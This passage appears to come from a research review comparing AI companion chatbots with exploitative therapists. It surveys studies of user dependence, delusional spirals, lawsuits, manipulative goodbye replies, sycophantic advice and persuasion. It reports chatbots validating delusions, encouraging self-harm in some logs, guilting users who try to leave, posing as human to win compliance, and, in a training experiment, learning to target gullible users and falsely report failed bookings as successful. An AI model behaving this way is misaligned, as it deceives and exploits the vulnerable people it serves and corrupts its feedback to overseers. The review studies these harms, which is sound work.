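Researchers can collect public posts from far more people than they can interview. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, started with 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, written between November 2022 and August 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find posts about AI as therapy or emotional support, and removed advertisements and irrelevant posts. This left 5,126 posts, of which 3,605 described the writer's own experience. The rest mostly asked for advice or for other people's experiences.

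Two language models then coded the posts. The researchers had tested the models on 100 posts they had coded themselves, and the therapeutic alliance was among the hardest things for the models to judge. Aghakhani and Rezapour counted an alliance as strongly aligned if a post described a strong emotional bond with the AI, help with therapeutic tasks such as coping or reflection, and support for the writer's own goals. They counted it as misaligned if all three were poor. The models found a strongly aligned alliance in 179 posts and a misaligned one in 83. Together these are only about 5% of the posts, because few writers mentioned all three parts.

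The three parts differed sharply in how strongly they were associated with the writer's overall opinion of the AI. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and only 0.12 for the bond. People who felt close to the AI were hardly more likely to speak well of it than people who did not. Posts that combined a strong bond with a negative opinion often described over-attachment, including addiction and emotional dependence. Misaligned alliances were more common when people used AI for companionship.

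Attachment and exploitation also occurred together in the therapist cases. Ada Zipkin believed she was in love with Dr Freeman, but the tasks he set her, such as building fences on a farm, served his goals instead of hers. Warmth would have been a poor test of whether her treatment was good. To judge a chatbot, it may be more useful to ask what the user is trying to achieve and whether the conversations help.

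The figure of 0.93 makes tasks look like a better predictor of a good experience than they are. A person who writes that ChatGPT helped them cope with panic attacks has both described a helpful task and expressed a favourable opinion, so the two codes will nearly always agree. The low figure for the bond is more informative because it shows that people can describe closeness to a chatbot and still complain.

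About half of the posts mentioned a risk or limitation, most often dependence, followed by worsening symptoms. Writers who compared AI with human therapy called it worse in 639 posts, better in 163 and complementary in 478. People who post in mental health forums are not typical chatbot users, and those with a problem have more reason to post. The study also does not track individuals over time, so it can't show whether the bond came before the dependence.

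### A week of conversations with Claude

Company logs avoid a problem with interviews and lawsuits, which cover only people who come forward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

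A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on these problems, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Finally, the software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that the researchers did not have to read users' private messages. In tests, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The small model also discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

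Severe cases were rare. In about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), Claude's answers had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with the same rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis.

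Most of these ratings concern what could happen to the user, and evidence that it did happen was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that seemed contrary to their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets a message may never return to say so.

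The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development. Among conversations with strong signs of attachment, the most common role users gave Claude was substitute therapist, ahead of romantic partner. People evidently use a general assistant to meet some of the emotional needs that companion apps are sold to satisfy.

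Users generally asked for the verdicts and complete scripts that Claude gave them. They wanted to know whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write. Claude gave direct commands less often, whereas Freeman gave orders that Zipkin tried to follow. The Claude conversations are closer to Gabbard's masochistic surrender, in which a therapist keeps giving in to a demanding patient. Conversations that distorted the user's view of reality usually escalated in this way, with the user asking for confirmation, receiving it and building on it. Conversations about moral judgements or actions were mostly stable.

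The summaries also contain evidence against one parallel with the therapist cases. Herschkopf cut Markowitz off from his sister, but in one group of highly dependent users, some avoided other sources of help even though Claude had recommended them. About a quarter of the conversations with strong signs of reliance involved users who had lost or rejected other support, but this may be why they turned to Claude.

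Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted value judgements that were not their own, and these users often expressed regret. This pattern resembles the experience of the former patients who were happy with a relationship until they saw it differently.

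Among the rated conversations, these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, but vulnerable users may also have become more likely to leave ratings or more willing to confide. Anthropic's study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a user who became dependent over several months, which is the kind of harm the therapist cases would lead one to expect.

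### Logs from people who developed delusions

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected complete chat histories from 19 users who had been harmed, totaling 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the users came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, and journalists referred others. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

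They defined 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had a language model apply them to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. Its accuracy varied by code, and its agreement with people about whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was little better than chance.

Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, but this figure is hard to interpret because it includes summarising what the user has just said to show understanding, which therapists do deliberately. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

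The chatbots often returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may have kept people talking, but this could also be because people who were already attached wrote more romantic messages and talked for longer.

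Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

Whether the chatbot led these users or followed them matters for any claim of exploitation. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to answer this with almost the same logs. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The model predicted the conversations significantly better when it allowed chatbots to influence users than when it allowed only users to influence chatbots.

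A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and was the larger effect after about two turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the greatest accumulated effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot had agreed with an idea, it tended to keep agreeing, much as each concession by a therapist makes the next easier to justify.

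These results show that one kind of message tends to follow another, but not that one causes the other. Something outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep, could have made a user more deluded for days and affected both the user's messages and the chatbot's. An experiment could establish the cause, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to try to make people deluded.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied a larger group in less detail. They analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected through an online form, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinically experienced raters judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of these. Isolation appeared in 57% of all the reports and relationship breakdown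 in 33%, and four people had died by suicide.

Most of the reports concerned ChatGPT and only one concerned Replika, which may reflect how many people use each product. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, but it applied to only a fifth of the cases. Relatives and others reported a loss of insight more often than the affected people did, by 38 percentage points. People experiencing a delusion often can't recognise it, so a company that relies on users' complaints will miss some of the worst cases.

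These three studies do not independently confirm one another, because they all drew on the same support group. None had a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The logs also come mostly from older models, especially GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models behaved better when given parts of these conversations, though none was free of the problem.

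The table of steps from the therapist cases has no row for delusions. The nearest human example is Freeman telling Zipkin that she had an unconscious desire to be a man, but he invented that idea and profited from the labour it justified. In the logs, the ideas developed in the exchanges between user and chatbot, and it is unclear whether anybody profited from their content. The clearest possible gain is the extra hours of use, which are worth little to a company if the user pays a fixed subscription or nothing. Training that rewards agreement is again a more likely cause than a commercial plan.

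### Allegations, one ruling and a settlement

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents that no researcher has seen, but most of what the public has learned from them so far is one side's allegations. In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a character and that its design was to blame.

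In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. Such protection would make claims based on what the chatbot told Setzer much harder to win. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, as Judge Myers had done in Julie Roy's case, so the ruling means that such a claim can go to trial but does not establish what happened to Setzer.

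Roy's case went to trial, where a jury heard from Hartogs's other patients, but the parties in Garcia's case settled. Her case was dismissed in October 2026, and the court never decided whether Character.AI had caused the death. A settlement may mean that a company expected to lose, or only that it wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Garcia also argued her case differently from Roy, who relied on a psychiatrist's fiduciary duty. Garcia mainly treated the app as a defective and dangerous product. A verdict for her would have shown that a company must make its chatbot reasonably safe, but not that it owes its users the loyalty a therapist owes a patient.

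OpenAI faces similar suits. Moore and colleagues mention seven that two legal groups filed in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The Lines suit concerns a user who had disclosed bipolar disorder. It raises the question of what a company must do once its product has information that a user is ill. A therapist who knew of the diagnosis would have to take it into account, and could not later offer the patient's apparent enjoyment of the sessions as a defense. A court would need to know what the system had stored and whether it used that information, so the company's records would matter more than the transcript.

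State governments have also sued. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's maker, alleging that it endangered children, and states sued OpenAI in June and October 2026. A state can enforce its consumer protection laws without waiting for an injured user to come forward, which matters if some users are content with a relationship that is harming them, or too unwell to see the harm. But an attorney general's complaint is still an allegation, and the state, like a family's lawyers, chooses the worst conversations it can find.

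No court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for this kind of harm. The cases are recent and settlements end them early, so the lack of such a ruling isn't evidence that the products are safe. Julie Roy's verdict came four years after she filed suit, and she was suing one man over conduct that other witnesses could describe.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company that Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a court filing listed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. The bankruptcy is not an admission that the allegations were true, and these statements don't show how much the lawsuits contributed to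 it.

It also complicates the idea that keeping lonely users is an easy way to make money. The same filing describes a large and engaged user base, but the company could not generate enough cash from it to cover its costs. A company short of money could be more tempted to exploit its most attached users by pressing them to pay, but there is no evidence that Character.AI did so.

A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company, and injured users must compete with other creditors for whatever is left. States can usually continue cases that enforce public safety or consumer law, though collecting money is harder. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. In November the court approved rules for bidding on the business, according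 to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

If no suitable buyer appears, the company says it will wind the platform down. Every relationship on it would then end at about the same time, whatever the users wanted. The company would be using an extreme form of the power that Lange described because it had run out of money.

A sale raises a different problem, because the conversations may be worth money to a buyer. The company told users that its privacy policy still applied and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reported that state attorneys general asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale of data. Users who confided in a character might never have imagined that another company could acquire what they said. If a buyer used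 those conversations against users' interests, the chat logs would not show the exploitation.

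## Controlled experiments with people

Experiments can separate a chatbot's effects on people from differences in who uses it, which interviews, logs and lawsuits can't do. Researchers randomly assign people to chatbots, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers have now run experiments on most of the steps in the therapist cases, in which a patient trusted the therapist, confided in him, did what he asked and then found it hard to leave. These experiments lasted from a few minutes to eight weeks, far less than the 29 years of Marty Markowitz's treatment.

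### Trust and benefit in treatment

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe a trial with 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

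In all three conditions, Therabot users improved by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations more than people on the waiting list. With a difference of 0.8, the average Therabot user would do better than about 79% of the people on the waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants also said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional and communicate with it about as well.

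The trial had no group who saw a human therapist, so it can't show that Therabot works as well as one. The comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from attention and hope. The result also doesn't extend to companion apps. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the researchers as pointing out that nobody has trained those apps to treat clinical symptoms or evaluated whether they do.

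Even so, the trial is the best evidence that people can form something like a therapeutic alliance with a chatbot and improve while they have it. Proposals to make chatbots colder for safety should weigh the possible loss of that benefit. Someone with worse intentions could also use the trust in such an alliance to exploit people.

### Drawing out personal details

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a dishonest operator could use a chatbot to collect personal details. The researchers wrote four sets of instructions, ran each on three openly available models, and randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of the 12 resulting chatbots. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using the chatbot.

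The ordinary version had no special instructions. The direct version asked openly for personal details at every turn, and the helpful version answered the user's question before asking. The sympathetic version did the same and also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and assured the user of confidentiality.

The direct and helpful versions collected the most details, with no significant difference between them. The sympathetic version collected fewer than either, but significantly more than the ordinary one. Based on the paper's test statistic, the choice of instructions accounts for about 44% of the variation in how participants ranked by how much they disclosed.

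Much of that large effect came from people answering the questions they were asked. The ordinary chatbot seldom asked for personal details, while the other three versions asked about equally often. But being asked in conversation does seem to matter. When an online form invited people to volunteer the same kind of information, only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of those three chatbots.

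Participants were more honest with the sympathetic chatbot than with the direct or helpful versions. The researchers checked some answers against participants' existing records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful version, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the helpful version. None reported any with the sympathetic version, which they trusted as much as the ordinary chatbot.

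The best style therefore depends on what the operator wants. Blunt questions produce more data, though some of it is invented. Sympathy produces less data, but it is more truthful and comes from people who see little risk. Someone who planned to exploit a person over months would presumably prefer sympathy, because a user who is interrogated is unlikely to come back.

Most of what people disclosed was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health problems and income less often. In the study, each person had a single conversation with a stranger's chatbot, and nobody used the details against them.

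### From trust to compliance

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by having a chatbot ask people for something. They told 22 volunteers that the study involved getting to know two people over WhatsApp for a week, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a human with six hours' training in scammers' methods, and the other was a software agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and denied being an AI.

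The chatbot and the human partner both followed a plan drawn from real scam playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. At the end of the week, participants trusted the chatbot more than the human on a combined scale (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. They also sent the chatbot 70 to 80% of their messages. One participant called its company "almost addictive". When the chatbot forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this.

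On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app. About 46% of participants installed it for the chatbot and 18% for the human. The request resembles the small first favour in the scam script.

The percentages make the compliance result look much stronger than it is. Of the 22 participants, about ten followed the chatbot's recommendation and about four followed the human's. If all four also followed the chatbot's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, but if none of them did, it would do so about 18% of the time. The chatbot also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the tool.

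The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their jobs, not experienced scammers working under threat. Gressel and colleagues accept that real criminals might have done better. The trust result is more convincing, since it draws on several established scales and each participant rated both partners. It shows that a chatbot can win a person's confidence while pretending to be human. Companion app users know they are talking to software, so the result is weaker evidence about them.

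*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on what people did, not only on what they said they believed.

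These results are strong evidence that a conversation with AI can get people to give money, but weak evidence that emotional trust is the reason. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage in debate to the amount of information it could produce quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI that was limited to writing at human speed and length. Julie Roy and Ada Zipkin obeyed their psychiatrists, but not because they had heard more facts than they could answer. The donors also gave to a real charity, so nobody exploited them.

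### Pressure at goodbye

The case histories gave reason to check whether AI companions resist when a user wants to leave, and users interviewed about their AI partners had described such resistance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often it happens and whether it works.

Researchers first audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of replies from PolyBuzz as manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for well-being.

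Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without protesting. But it differs from the other apps in several ways, including its legal form as a public benefit corporation and its lack of paid extras, so this one app can't show that the business model is the reason. The audit also counts against the idea that chatbots escalate slowly, as the therapists did, because the other companions protested when users tried to leave after four messages, before any relationship existed.

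The audit used software in place of human users, so it could not show how people would react. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random, five of them modelled on those in the audit, and could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. A separate group of 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

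| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered it | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in text | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |

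All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The hint was by far the most effective. It increased the number of messages by 1.31 standard deviations and kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×" is less dramatic than it sounds, because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages.

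Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

Guilt played no measurable part, which is surprising given how often lovesick therapists and Replika companions appealed to it. But participants had known the chatbot for only fifteen minutes. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it evidently does not depend on a bond. It is still unknown whether a plea works better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

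The last column of the table matters most for regulation. Clinging and coercive replies made people want to quit, so a company that listens to its customers has some reason to remove them. The hint didn't make anyone want to quit. It was the most effective method and the least likely to bring complaints, much as patients who were happy with an exploitative therapist did not report him.

### A month with a warmer chatbot

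In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how attachment develops over time. They worked with Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship: showing emotion, claiming to have its own experiences, saying more about itself and taking an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction in fixed amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

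In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional or political topics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Every week, participants rated their feelings on scales of 0 to 100.

The warmer versions made participants feel 10 points more understood than the colder ones did, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also raised reliance and comfort with disclosing personal matters by 2 or 3 points each, and interest in having an AI companion in future by about 6 points.

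Meanwhile, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting without liking, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. About 23% of participants wanted their chatbot more over the month while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

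A month of these conversations did people no measurable good. The difference in emotional health between people who used warm versions and those who used cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of only 0.05 either way. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this faded. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

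These findings come closest to the clinical worry that a helper can create a need and then meet it, but they are modest. Six points out of 100 does not amount to an obsession, the "wanting" score rests largely on how sad participants felt in the last week of a pleasant routine, and nobody gained at the participants' expense. The researchers call the wanting pattern a signal of dependency, but it is not a diagnosis.

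People became most attached to a moderately warm version and less attached to the warmest, which they found off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment. A company that made its chatbot warmer because users preferred that in short tests could therefore reach that level of warmth without intending to make anyone dependent.

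Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The most quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have been lonelier to begin with.

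Taking the chatbot away is a better test of that question. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned 14 days or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and saw more people in person. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and without it they asked other people for help. An assistant may therefore isolate people simply by being convenient, whereas Herschkopf told Markowitz to stay away from his sister.

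De Freitas and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study of theirs in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, largely because people felt heard. That relief is compatible with greater loneliness over several weeks, since talking to a companion could displace the human contact that would help for longer. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

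### Advice that takes the user's side

A therapist who always agreed with a patient could unintentionally damage the patient's other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can do the same. Across two experiments, 1,604 people received advice about a conflict from either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. The conflict was imaginary in one experiment and came from the participants' own lives in the other.

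People who got sycophantic advice were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28% for imaginary quarrels and 10% for real ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again. One reason may be that the model rarely mentioned the other person's point of view.

The experiments measured what people intended to do that day, not whether they later made up with anyone. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. Still, these are the only experiments covered here in which the same behaviour both worked against users' probable interests and made them more likely to return. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would reward that behaviour, even if no one there had noticed it.

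Trust was equally misleading in a study of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model shifted belief substantially in both directions, and the people it misled reported more trust in AI than the people it corrected. A later correction reversed the damage, and instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

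### Whether knowing the user helps

Exploitative therapists used what they knew about their patients, as Freeman did with Zipkin's inheritance. Experiments so far have found little sign that personal knowledge makes chatbots much more persuasive. If it did, memory would be one of their most dangerous features.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people noticed when their chatbot had memory. It scored 84 out of 100 for remembering them, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but made no difference to how much people liked it, how helpful they found it or how they felt after a month. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so people may mistake a chatbot's warmth for knowledge of them.

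*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and over a third of the change was still there a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased the change by less than one percentage point.

These experiments tested fairly bland uses of personal knowledge, such as recalling last week's conversation or fitting an argument to someone's age and politics. Nobody instructed the chatbots to find a person's weakest point and exploit it. The results give good reason to doubt that memory makes chatbots irresistible, but they don't show what would happen if a chatbot reminded a widow of her husband whenever her subscription was about to lapse.

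*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most reassuring experiment on covert influence, which is also one of the longest. In it, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. Some had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

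Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate the political danger, because nobody has to have one in ordinary life. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) supports this conclusion with its finding that models told to argue a side clearly shifted people's views, while ordinary informational chat had no detectable effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside studies.

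That argument applies poorly to intimate advice, though it is sound for elections. Few people ask a chatbot to change their mind about economic policy, but many ask it whether to leave their partner, and so start the open conversation themselves. The therapists did not rely on stealth either. Hartogs told Roy directly that sex would help her, and gave his reasons.

Another difference is that most of the political studies tested persuasion, while the therapist cases mostly involved manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

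### What nobody can ethically test

Experiments have shown that people can trust a chatbot about as much as they say they would trust a professional, and that they answer truthfully when questioned sympathetically. They have also shown that a well-chosen reply delays people who want to leave a conversation, and that a warmer manner increases attachment without improving well-being. One small study has tested whether personal trust leads to compliance, using a harmless request. No experiment has followed the same person from trusting a chatbot to confiding in it and then losing something to it because of what they confided.

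An experiment that did so would have to exploit people. Gressel and colleagues ruled out romance, money and anything longer than a week, and checked the conversations twice a day for signs of distress. They also screened out volunteers who were already severely distressed. These were the right decisions, but they removed the people and conditions that matter most in the clinical record. Fully informed consent would not solve the problem, because somebody who knows the chatbot will try to exploit them is no longer in the position of a patient.

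Researchers can avoid part of this problem by taking away a suspected harm instead of adding one, as Zhao and colleagues did. A company could stop its companion app from protesting at goodbyes for a random half of existing users, then compare how long the two groups stay, what they spend and how often they see their friends. If the users without the protests spent less and were better off, this would be direct evidence that the company had been profiting at their expense. Only the company could run that test, and it might not want to know the result. Outsiders can ask volunteers to give up their companion for a few weeks, but the users who depend on it most are the least likely to agree.

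## Tests and training experiments on the models themselves

Researchers can train a chatbot on simulated users and see what it learns, without putting anyone at risk. They can also give finished models prepared conversations and score the replies.

### How manipulation can arise without anyone planning it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what might happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. They began with a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which already had safety training and rarely did anything harmful. They then repeated four steps:

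1. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. That model gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down on the users' behalf.
3. The researchers adjusted the chatbot so that replies like the approved ones became more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The adjusted chatbot talked to more simulated users.

At first, all the simulated users were ready to reward bad behaviour. Some wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. Others wanted to book a ticket, and tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot said the booking had failed. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug-taking and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

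Most people who discuss their problems with a chatbot would probably not reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers made the users who did a minority. The background notes on these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on the other users implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to treat the other 98% properly. It learned to do this even when it was not told who was gullible.

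Suppose two of 100 users want encouragement to do something harmful. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 of them, and one that encourages everyone pleases two. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it wants pleases all 100. Training that rewards pleasing users therefore pushes the model towards telling them apart, whether or not anyone at the company wants or notices this.

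Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They first mixed existing safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. They then used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. That often helped, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging customers from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

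Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as before its training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation and did not test real users. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people would reward manipulation, but it shows that a few might be enough for a model to learn it. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model, also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of training.

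### What later experiments found

Real people reward agreement in their ratings much less consistently than those simulated users did. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) analysed three large collections of human ratings comparing chatbots' answers. In one, from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal. People often preferred agreement where it was warranted, such as when the user was right.

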